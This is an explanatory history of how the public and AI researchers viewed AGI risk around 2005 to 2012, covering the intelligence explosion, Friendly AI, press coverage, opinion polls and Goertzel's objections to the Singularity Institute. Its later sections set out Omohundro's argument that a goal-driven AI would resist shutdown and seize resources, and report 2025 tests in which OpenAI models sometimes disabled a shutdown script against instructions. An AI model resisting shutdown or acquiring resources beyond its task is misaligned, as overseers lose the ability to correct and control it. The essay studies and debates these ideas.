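# How the Public and AI Researchers Saw AGI Risk in the Late 2000s, and How This Shaped the Early AI Safety Movement

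## What AGI meant in the late 2000s, and who was discussing its dangers

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most intellectual tasks a human can. Between about 2005 and 2011, a small group of writers, philosophers and programmers argued that such a machine could destroy humanity, and that work on the problem should start before anyone knew how to build one. Most AI researchers thought the idea far-fetched. The people who took it seriously founded the first organisations in what became the field of AI safety.

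### General and narrow AI

Nearly all AI in the late 2000s was narrow AI, meaning programs for one kind of task. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book they edited, gave chess, medical diagnosis, driving and algebra as examples. They noted that some programs played chess well and others checked theorems in a particular kind of logic, but none was good at logical and mathematical reasoning in general. An AGI would solve problems in many unrelated domains, learn from its surroundings and teachers, and get better at unfamiliar problems as it gained experience.

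A machine passes the Turing test if someone conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human. Pennachin and Goertzel thought passing was enough to show general intelligence but not necessary, since a program without a body might reason very well and still talk unconvincingly about having the flu. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction by another researcher in the field, cites a definition on which the system has the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience", so a system could count as general without already being able to do everything.

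The name was new. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that the book's working title around 2002 was "Real AI", which seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on technology and its risks, but Goertzel found that out only years later. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but it implied that everyone else's programs were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

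### What AI could do, and what it had promised

In October 2005, BillK (2005) posted a new article by John Markoff of the New York Times to extropy-chat, a mailing list for futurists, in reply to a thread titled *Any progress towards AI at all?* Five robot vehicles had just driven themselves around a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert. Markoff saw this as a sign of revival in a field that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered", and attributed the revival largely to a move from logical rules to statistical methods. His other examples of AI in use were telephone lines that recognised speech and a robot vacuum cleaner.

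In 2008, human-level machines were still very far from any program then running. In December 2009, MIT News reported in *Rethinking artificial intelligence* on a new five-year, $5 million project to rebuild the field's foundations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told the reporter that the reality of AI was "not dazzling, but still impressive". No program in the annual Turing test contests had yet convincingly passed for human. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, proposed that the project instead test whether a machine could read a simple children's book, understand what the story was about and explain it in its own words. The reporter was unsure whether five years would be long enough.

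Researchers also remembered the last time people had made such predictions. Herbert Simon, who had attended the 1956 conference that launched the field, predicted in the 1960s that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. In 1970 Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Then, in the mid-1980s, commercial and government funding disappeared, and people in the field began to talk about an "AI winter".

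On Wang's account, mainstream AI research moved gradually to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had turned out to be so hard. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build an integrated system and failed. Pennachin and Goertzel thought their colleagues were wrong to give up on integrated general systems because of this failure, which they blamed on the project's lack of any theory of mind. They wrote that AGI work now had "a bit of a bad reputation", as if its practitioners were building a perpetual motion machine. After decades of assurances that human-level AI was coming soon, the computer scientist Peter Kassan set out reasons in *Skeptic* magazine why it had proved harder than anyone anticipated.

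A long run of missed forecasts is good evidence that the forecasters were unreliable but weaker evidence about what machines will eventually do, and the people worried about AGI relied on that difference. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) conceded that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within the next few decades. But they argued that past underestimates of the difficulty did not guarantee that AI would never succeed, and that with so much at stake it seemed best to plan for the possibility.

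### The intelligence explosion

A machine that matched people would be disruptive, but AGI came to be seen as a possible threat to humanity's survival because of an older idea about what might happen next. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could improve on that, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion.

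Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000, and he was not mainly trying to warn people about it. His first sentence is that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He acknowledged the danger in a condition, writing that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The people who took up the idea in the 2000s worried mostly about whether that condition would be met.

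By definition, a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. The definition does not settle how fast later improvements arrive. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing pressures: each advance makes an AI better at AI research, but the easiest advances come first, so returns may diminish. They expected the first pressure to win, and quickly. An intelligence explosion so fast that people have no time to react or correct mistakes is called a hard takeoff.

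### Three meanings of "singularity"

Outsiders were more likely to encounter these ideas through the word "singularity", which caused confusion because people used it to mean at least three things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to distinguish these meanings (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word for a limit on prediction. At a symposium that NASA sponsored, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky explained the reasoning with chess: to know where the computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play as well as Deep Blue, and in the same way nobody can foresee what a mind much smarter than their own will do. Vinge did not insist that the mind be an AI. Computer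 networks might "wake up", people might merge with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain. He would be surprised, he wrote, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he named human extinction as one possible result. (He did not claim to have invented the term, and traced it to a remark of John von Neumann's.)

The inventor Ray Kurzweil meant something closer to the opposite. The accelerating-change school, which Yudkowsky associates with him, holds that technological progress feeds on itself and follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so a careful forecaster can predict roughly when new technologies will arrive. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that Kurzweil expected 20,000 years' worth of progress in the 21st century and put the singularity in 2045.

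The third meaning is Good's explosion, with its loop of machines improving machines.

These ideas can support one another in mild forms, but their strong forms contradict one another, as Yudkowsky's example shows. Suppose someone extends Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 and uses it to predict what the world's computers will be doing by then. This is the kind of forecast Kurzweil makes. A follower of Vinge has to reject it because it extends past the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, after which nobody can predict anything. A believer in Good's intelligence explosion has to reject it too, because progress will depart from the old curve once machines do the designing at machine speed.

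The Singularity Institute accepted one sense of "the Singularity" and rejected another. Yudkowsky and colleagues based their case on Good's intelligence explosion, but said that they did not know when it would come and that AI was probably a software problem that would not "fall to Moore's Law". They also contributed to the confusion between the two senses by writing on the same opening page that later authors had called Good's explosion "the Singularity", and citing both Kurzweil and Vinge.

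Because both ideas were called the singularity, people who found the date 2045 absurd could easily dismiss Good's argument along with it, though the date alone gave them no reason to. The astronomer Martin Rees might have been an ally, since his book *Our Final Century* dealt with threats to civilisation. According to Burden, however, he placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Yudkowsky complained that newspaper readers kept reinventing a fourth meaning, in which the singularity was "geek religion".

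### Existential risk and Friendly AI

Two further terms come from the people warning about AGI. The first is "existential risk", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a future in which people survive but can never again achieve much. It excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrible, because humanity could eventually rebuild.

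In 2002, Bostrom listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways intelligent life could die out suddenly. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. He ranked this risk fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, though he offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

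The Singularity Institute called its remedy Friendly AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues defined it as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". Stability mattered because, in Good's explosion, a machine would rewrite itself many times and could lose its good intentions in any of those rewrites. They thought stability was achievable, and argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. In the same way, a machine that had the right goals, and could foresee what a change to its own code would do, should protect those goals. Choosing the goals was harder, since an AI that kept the moral values of 1800, they pointed out, might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

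### The people involved

Most AI researchers worked on narrow problems in universities and companies, and few of them wrote about machines that could outthink people. The president of their professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI.

The AGI community was the small minority of AI researchers who openly aimed at general intelligence. About 40 researchers attended its 2006 workshop. Wang explains that the community started its own conferences in 2008 and journal in 2009 because mainstream researchers did not share its outlook.

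Those warning of the risk gathered around Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and around Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They had ties to the people trying to build AGI. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter to Pennachin and Goertzel's book, and Legg, who had given AGI its name, received a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch before co-founding the AI company DeepMind.

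The press and the public mostly knew the subject from films and from two pieces of writing. The first was *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that three technologies, robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, threatened to make humans "an endangered species". Within months Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, wrote about the "buzz" around the essay and Joy's appearance on CNN. Joy called for restrictions on the technologies themselves. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a treaty could hardly enforce such restrictions, given how much countries stood to gain from AI.

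The other was Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which Wang counts among several books that were less technical than the AGI researchers' own but more influential. Kurzweil was hopeful, while Joy was frightened. Joy dated the start of his unease to the day in 1998 when he ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar.

### Dates, 2000 to 2012

Most of these dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

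- **April 2000:** *Wired* published Joy's essay.
- **July 2000:** Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute.
- **2002:** Bostrom published his paper on existential risks.
- **2005:** Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute.
- **2006:** The AGI community held its first workshop. In November Springer brought out *Artificial General Intelligence*, the collection that Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) edited.
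- **2008:** The AGI conferences began. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI appeared in the academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
- **November and December 2008:** Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion in a series of blog posts.
- **2008 to 2009:** The AAAI panel studied long-term AI futures.
- **February 2009:** Yudkowsky started Less Wrong, a group blog about reasoning where the Singularity Institute found many of its recruits.
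- **December 2009:** Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Friendly AI for the first time in their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, then in its third edition.
- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind.
- **2012:** Better hardware let researchers scale up neural networks, a decades-old technique, and the deep learning boom began.

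## What the public read and believed about dangerous machines

Few people outside these small circles had read Good or Yudkowsky. Most came across intelligent machines in newspapers and films, but neither is a reliable guide to what they believed, because editors choose what to print and many people enjoy films about killer robots without expecting them to become real. Evidence about beliefs has to come from opinion polls, and in these years pollsters asked about robot cleaners and talking computers but not about whether machines might escape human control.

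### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the fullest evidence on press coverage. The two computer scientists collected every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than 3 million in all, and extracted more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI by searching for "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

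They then paid three people to read each paragraph, at 15 cents a time, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The readers scored how relevant the paragraph was to AI, and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also chose from a fixed list any hopes and concerns it expressed. The hopes included better healthcare, and the concerns included lost jobs, killer drones and loss of control. One example of loss of control was Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

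Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of articles mentioning AI fell after 1987, as the AI winter set in, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose sharply from late 2009. Between 2005 and 2009, the subjects most closely associated with AI in the newspaper included search engines, voice recognition, games and GPS. "Doomsday" appears in Fast and Horvitz's sample of subjects only for 2010 to 2015.

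Fear of losing control of AI rarely appeared. Fast and Horvitz found 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles annually. The true number may be lower, since they counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers marked the concern. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military AI, about a fifth of those it counted did not express the concern. Mentions of loss of control more than tripled as a proportion of AI articles between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, but they were so few that a handful of articles could change the figure for any one year.

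The optimism score is also hard to interpret. A paragraph could count as optimistic because it reported a technical breakthrough, and "lack of progress" was on the list of concerns. Someone who feared AGI would have found the breakthrough worrying and the lack of progress reassuring. So the two-to-one or three-to-one ratio mostly reflects that the newspaper presented AI as a promising technology, and it is weak evidence of whether anyone thought a much more capable version would be safe.

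Fast and Horvitz described the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion, and chose it because no other collection of articles goes back so far. It is a weak proxy, because the paper's readers were not a cross-section of Americans, and its paragraphs record what reporters wrote or scientists told them, not what readers thought. Coverage can also grow simply because there is more news. To test whether their findings applied more widely, Fast and Horvitz used the rated paragraphs to train a program to recognise fear of losing control, then ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit and found a similar rise. But Reddit's users were hardly a cross-section of the public either, and the posts date from 2010 to 2015, so they provide almost no evidence about the late 2000s.

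Horvitz also co-chaired the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, and he and Fast drew on its work when they decided which hopes and concerns to track. They did not know what had caused the rise in coverage from late 2009, but they noted that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page Times story about the panel's meeting. The counts are probably sound, since outsiders rated the paragraphs and anyone can look up the articles. The hint that a story about Horvitz's own panel helped to start the rise deserves more caution, because many other things happened in 2009.

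### Reporters at the Singularity Summits

The Singularity Summits, the Singularity Institute's annual conferences, provide some of the best examples of how reporters treated the idea of dangerous AGI, which article counts do not show. The organisers charged only $50 for the 2007 Summit in San Francisco, when such an event would normally cost hundreds. Emerson (2007), the institute's executive director, explained in the invitation, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, that the low price was meant to attract a large audience and "raise awareness".

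The San Francisco Chronicle previewed the Summit in Abate (2007), *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*. The article begins with the robots that scientists and writers had imagined for decades, which could do everything "from cooking your eggs to enslaving your planet", and says that this kind of AI had never happened. Abate wrote that the participants were wondering whether they would get the kindly Commander Data of *Star Trek* or the killer machines of *I, Robot*. He also asked why anyone should take AI seriously when its promoters had oversold it so far. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and the Summit's principal backer, replied that people had overcorrected and now underestimated it.

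Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason* magazine, put the attendance at about 600 "technosavants". His report, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), took the subject seriously despite its joking headline. He explained the three meanings of "singularity" and gave space to Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who doubted that progress in general was accelerating and pointed to the steady growth of the world economy. He also reported the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's warning that self-improving machines would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bailey considered whether only governments should be allowed to own such machines, but decided this would not work because governments can behave badly too and someone would build an AI in secret. He concluded that "we should all hope for and support" the Singularity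 Institute's attempt to build a friendly AI first, a position few mainstream AI researchers would have taken.

Fox News' *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans*, a more conventional news story about the same weekend, reported that Yudkowsky's greatest fear was of a brilliant inventor creating a self-improving but amoral AI "that turns hostile". Whether the word "hostile" was Yudkowsky's or the reporter's, it fits the films better than the argument for AI risk, in which a machine like Bostrom's giant calculator kills without ill will. The story then reported that critics called the catastrophe the "nerdocalypse" and complained that the predictions drew as much on science fiction as on science.

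By October 2009 the Summit had moved to New York and a weekend ticket cost $498. According to *Machine Intelligence*, a Forbes article (Myers, 2009), more than 800 people attended. Two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they thought the singularity was vital to their long-term investments. The audience applauded Kurzweil wildly, but one of its favourite talks was about self-driving cars. After that talk, an insurance agent asked what would happen to collision insurance if nobody had accidents any more.

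The Forbes article had a lot about brain implants and very little about why anyone thought AGI was dangerous. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, told Myers that people living after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world", but the article does not explain how this might happen. Myers also mentioned the "cargo-cult enthusiasm" around the subject and quoted a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science, who had not attended, as saying that human-level AI was nowhere close and that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

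Four articles about one organisation's conferences are a small sample, and they probably overstate how much the press as a whole cared. They suggest that reporters were more often curious than contemptuous. But the reporters presented extinction as one of several predictions, alongside immortality and robot cars, made by a colourful group of technology enthusiasts.

### Films and fiction

Reporters mentioned films partly because their readers already knew them. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, observed that most people knew robots from science fiction and popular culture, though nobody had built anything like Data or HAL, the computer in *2001*. These fictional machines made the danger easy to describe, but they also made it easy for people to dismiss.

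Both effects are visible in how readers of Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, responded to the July 2009 story about the AAAI panel. A user called Strudelkugel posted a summary under the title *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, and hundreds of comments followed. One of the first commenters joked that "first they terminate you", then "they governate you", a pun on Arnold Schwarzenegger's move from playing the Terminator to governing California. Another comment was titled "Scientists watch too many movies". A third commenter thought there had been no advances in machine intelligence that should worry anyone whose job involved making decisions. Someone else called the subject old news because Bill Joy had written about it in 2000.

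One commenter argued that films give machines human emotions, including a wish to stay alive, but that a real AI might have no emotions and might not mind being switched off, so worrying about it was silly. This is a reasonable objection to *The Terminator*, but it does not answer Omohundro, who had described purely rational machines. He argued that a machine would protect itself, even without fearing death, because it could not pursue its goals if someone shut it down. People who knew of the danger only from films could refute the film version and believe they had dealt with his argument.

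There is surprisingly little evidence on whether films also made people afraid of AI. The most relevant survey comes from about a decade later. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people chosen to represent the British population. A quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, and 44% of respondents had heard the idea that AI might allow computers to become more powerful than people. Yet only 14 respondents mentioned fiction. The specific works they named were all films or television series, with *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* named six times and *The Terminator* twice.

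Cave and colleagues thought this was too few people to support any conclusion. They were also surprised that only 39% of people with less education and lower incomes had heard of machines becoming more powerful than us, compared with 47% of people with more of both. British tabloids often illustrated even harmless AI stories with pictures of the Terminator. If tabloids and blockbusters had been the main way the idea spread, the gap would probably have been smaller or reversed. But people may absorb an idea from a film and forget where they got it.

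### What pollsters asked

American pollsters had asked about machines for decades, but mostly about jobs. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* describes a 1965 Harris poll in which only 8% of Americans felt threatened by automation at work. According to GovAI's *Trend across time*, the US National Science Foundation asked in eight surveys between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated.

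Pew Research Center's *Life in 2050* (2010) was the American poll that came closest to asking about AGI. In April 2010, interviewers telephoned 1,546 adults and asked what would happen over the next 40 years, putting some questions to only half of them. Of those asked about computers, 81% thought that machines would definitely or probably be able to converse just like a human being by 2050. Most of the public therefore accepted one premise behind the worry about AGI, that machines would eventually match people at something as difficult as conversation.

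Pew Research Center also asked about disasters, but not about whether those conversational computers might be dangerous. Among respondents, 58% thought another world war was at least probable, 53% thought the same of a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States, and 31% thought an asteroid would hit the earth. Pew also asked whether Jesus Christ would return, and 41% thought he would.

Eurobarometer ran a much larger survey, entirely about robots, in February and March 2012. Interviewers visited 26,751 people in their homes across the 27 member states of the European Union. The resulting report, *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), states in the introduction to its results that "misconceptions and fears" often influence how people see robots, and that understanding public opinion would help to improve robots' image.

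The respondents were not especially fearful. The European Commission (2012) reported that 70% of them had a positive view of robots, rising to 88% among those who had some personal experience with them. However, 87% had never used one, according to the robotics news site Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012). Swedes and Danes were the most enthusiastic, while 44% of Greeks had a negative view. People liked the idea of robots working in space and in factories but disliked the idea of them looking after children or elderly parents, and many would have felt uneasy about a robot walking the dog.

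In 2012, 91% of respondents agreed that robots need careful management and 70% agreed that they steal people's jobs, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015). Gnambs and Appel's *Are robots becoming unpopular?* reproduces the definition that interviewers read out first, which described a robot as a machine that "can assist humans in everyday tasks", such as a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner or a search and rescue machine. Respondents thinking of such machines could have wanted careful management to prevent injuries, so the 91% cannot be taken as a measure of concern about machines that outthink people.

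Between 2005 and 2012, nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the public about losing control of AI or AI causing human extinction. Bruce Klein ran an online poll in 2007, but it reached only people who chose to take part, so its results can't be generalized to the public.

The polls and newspaper counts don't show how worried the public was about dangerous machines in this period. A large minority might have said they were worried if anyone had asked. Most people might never have thought about it outside a cinema, or might have thought about it and found it ridiculous. The people at the Singularity Institute knew that most AI researchers disagreed with them, but nobody can now say whether the public did too. For the same reason, there is no good evidence that films had frightened the public about AI, as some complained. Most Europeans who gave their opinion of robots in 2012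 approved of them.

### Once pollsters asked about extinction

Monmouth University (2015) telephoned 1,005 American adults in spring 2015 for one of the earliest representative polls on AI. It found that 44% were worried about an existential threat from AI and 55% were not, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). Only 11% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 42% expected more harm than good. A year later the British Science Association found that 36% of the British public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016).

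People might have answered differently in 2009. By 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk had called AI our biggest existential threat, and newspapers were reporting his worries along with Stephen Hawking's. Some respondents were probably reacting to those warnings. Others may never have considered the matter until a telephone interviewer raised it, and it is easy to say that you are somewhat worried.

European opinion of robots has become less favourable since 2012, though it is still mostly positive. The proportion of people who thought robots were good for society fell from 76% in 2012 to 72% in 2014. In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), which asked about robots and AI together, it was a little over 60%. Gnambs and Appel found that general attitudes to robots became less favourable between 2012 and 2017, with a larger drop for robots at work, so the decline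 began well before chatbots became a public concern. Support for careful management also fell, from 91% in 2012 to 84% in the 2025 report. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) attributed this support to a wish for privacy and transparency in the workplace.

Americans are more pessimistic. In a mid-2025 YouGov poll, summarised by Longterm Wiki, 47% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 43% were worried that it could contribute to human extinction. The second figure is almost identical to Monmouth's from ten years earlier, although AI had improved enormously in between. The pollsters asked different questions, so the match may be a coincidence. But if fear of extinction grew substantially among Americans, these polls suggest that much of the growth came before 2015, when nobody was measuring it.

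## The argument that AGI would probably destroy humanity, and the objections to it

In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans said they worried about an existential threat from AI. They may have meant either that AGI could cause human extinction or that it probably will unless its builders start from a design they can prove safe. Some of the Singularity Institute's best-informed critics accepted the weaker claim but disagreed with the institute about the stronger one.

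### The weak claim and the strong claim

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, agreed with Bostrom that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI. He rejected the strong claim, which he named the Scary Idea. He had recently blogged about his own AGI project, and people influenced by the Singularity Institute had left many comments hoping it would fail before it killed everyone. One of them told him that going ahead without being 100% sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust".

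Someone who holds only the weak claim can keep building AGI carefully, as people do with other dangerous technologies. But Goertzel pointed out that anyone who holds the strong claim should stop building AGI, stop publishing papers on how to build it, and work only on finding a safe design.

The strong claim also needs much more support. Yudkowsky himself had warned against inferring what a machine would do from what it could do, in a passage that the LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* reproduces. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but predicting that it will requires some reason to think it would want to. Likewise, a machine's ability to overwhelm humanity does not show that it would decide to. Anyone making the strong claim therefore has to explain what the machine would be trying to do, and why its builders would have failed to give it better aims.

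Goertzel could not find such an explanation written down in one place, so he put one together from what he had read and heard. It has four premises:

1. Few possible minds are friendly to humans, so a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might not be good enough.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
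4. A hard takeoff that starts from a design nobody has proved friendly will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises. For extinction to come about in this way, a hard takeoff has to happen and it has to end badly, and the claims about minds and values are reasons for expecting the bad ending. Someone who gives a takeoff a 70% chance, and a bad ending another 70% if it happens, should put the chance of both at 49%. So a person can find every step plausible and still not think that extinction by this route is probable. (Disaster could also arrive more slowly, which this sum leaves out.)

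Stephen Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot is a useful test of the premises. Suppose the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible, and it is intelligent enough to understand the world and make long plans.

### Few possible minds are friendly

To defend this premise, Yudkowsky (2006) first explained why people resemble one another. In this draft of the chapter he published in 2008, he asked readers to imagine a complex adaptation that depends on ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one organism in 1,024 would have all ten, so the adaptation would almost never work and natural selection could not favour it. Complex adaptations therefore have to be nearly universal within a species. This is why people in every known culture feel joy, anger and fear, and why you can often predict what a stranger will do by imagining yourself in their place.

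Machines do not share this ancestry. Yudkowsky pictured a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle in one corner, biological life in a slightly larger circle around it, and AIs anywhere on the rest of the map. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a blog post on the same theme, he compared the term "AI" to a single name for everything that is not a duck.

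He thought people forgot this without noticing. The covers of old science fiction magazines showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would share the artist's taste in women. The artist might reply that an advanced alien would re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin, but an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

A strange mind is not necessarily dangerous, so the argument also needs a reason to expect harm. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) offers one by arguing against the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. Omohundro had ten minutes to present the paper at the first AGI conference, and he spent much of that time on his example of a chess robot, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

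The robot's goal gives it reasons to do several things besides play chess. It should improve its own software, which would help it win more games for the rest of its existence. It should protect its goal, because a later version of itself that preferred checkers would win fewer games of chess. It should prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. It should also acquire space, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and its own goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro told the conference that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

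This assumes that the robot pursues its goal consistently, which people often fail to do. Omohundro drew on economics to explain why he expected consistency. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel and time without ever being better off by their own standards. A machine able to inspect its own code would find and remove faults like this, because they waste resources it could use to pursue its goal. He admitted a few exceptions to the rule that a machine would keep its goals. For example, it might add a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

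Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that such a machine could endanger humans because they need scarce resources that it could use for something else. They called the idea of machines resenting their low status "the stuff of science fiction". In his best-known sentence on the subject, which Sotala and Yampolskiy quote in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are made of "atoms which it can use for something else".

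Goertzel found the premise reasonably plausible but was not convinced. He suggested that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would stop a machine from squashing other minds, though he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he gave the example of a machine that reshapes every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He felt this goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, replied that it was stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with that goal would have no reason to give it up.

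Further on, Goertzel made the better argument that working everything out from an explicit goal takes a great deal of computation. A real machine might therefore depend partly on processes that no explicit goal controls, and its aims might then drift as it gained experience. On this view, the chess robot would never become a problem, because by the time it was clever enough to seize the world's computers, it would have lost its obsession with chess. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but fairly added that the Singularity Institute had no rigorous argument that such a single-minded machine could exist.

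In the LessWrong thread about Goertzel's post, one commenter argued that a very intelligent machine would need empathy because cooperation pays off in the long run. Another asked how much empathy he had for an E. coli bacterium. A third brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. By this argument, the machine might leave some jobs to people because it couldn't do everything at once. But the principle assumes that you can't take your trading partner apart and build a more useful one from the pieces, and several commenters pointed out that a powerful enough machine could.

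Goertzel's most damaging objection was that "nobody is advocating building a random mind". He made it to Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute in 2010, when she guest-lectured in a class he taught with his father at Rutgers University. He argued that the people building AGI would choose goals that looked friendly and a design roughly like the human mind, and would then raise the machine with care. This seems right. Most possible arrangements of steel girders would fall down, but we can't infer much about bridges from that, because engineers don't arrange girders at random. The size of the space of possible minds matters only if builders can't reliably hit the small friendly part of it. Kaj Sotala's draft reply, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, therefore dealt with how hard it would be for a machine to come to see the world in human terms.

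Goertzel also rejected Omohundro's drives, arguing that they would appear only if many separate AIs were competing for resources. This objection is weaker. Omohundro had said that competition removes only the faults that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving machine would look for all its faults. Even without rivals, the chess robot would have a reason to protect itself if a person tried to unplug it.

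Later AI systems cannot show what most possible minds are like, because companies have built only a few kinds and trained the best-known ones on huge amounts of human writing. That supports Goertzel's point about random minds. The systems do provide some evidence about Omohundro's drives. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, several OpenAI models sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a set of maths problems. In some runs they did this despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. The models may have learned in training to finish whatever they start, but this would still fit Omohundro's argument, which was that an AI would resist being shut down because it could then no longer achieve its goals, whether or not it feared death.

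### Human value is complex and fragile

To build a friendly AGI deliberately, its builders must be able to specify what would make it friendly. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought this would be very hard, because what people ultimately value is extremely complicated, and people cannot see how complicated by looking inward. Sotala and Yampolskiy give an example of how a sensible-sounding goal could go wrong. A machine built to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide.

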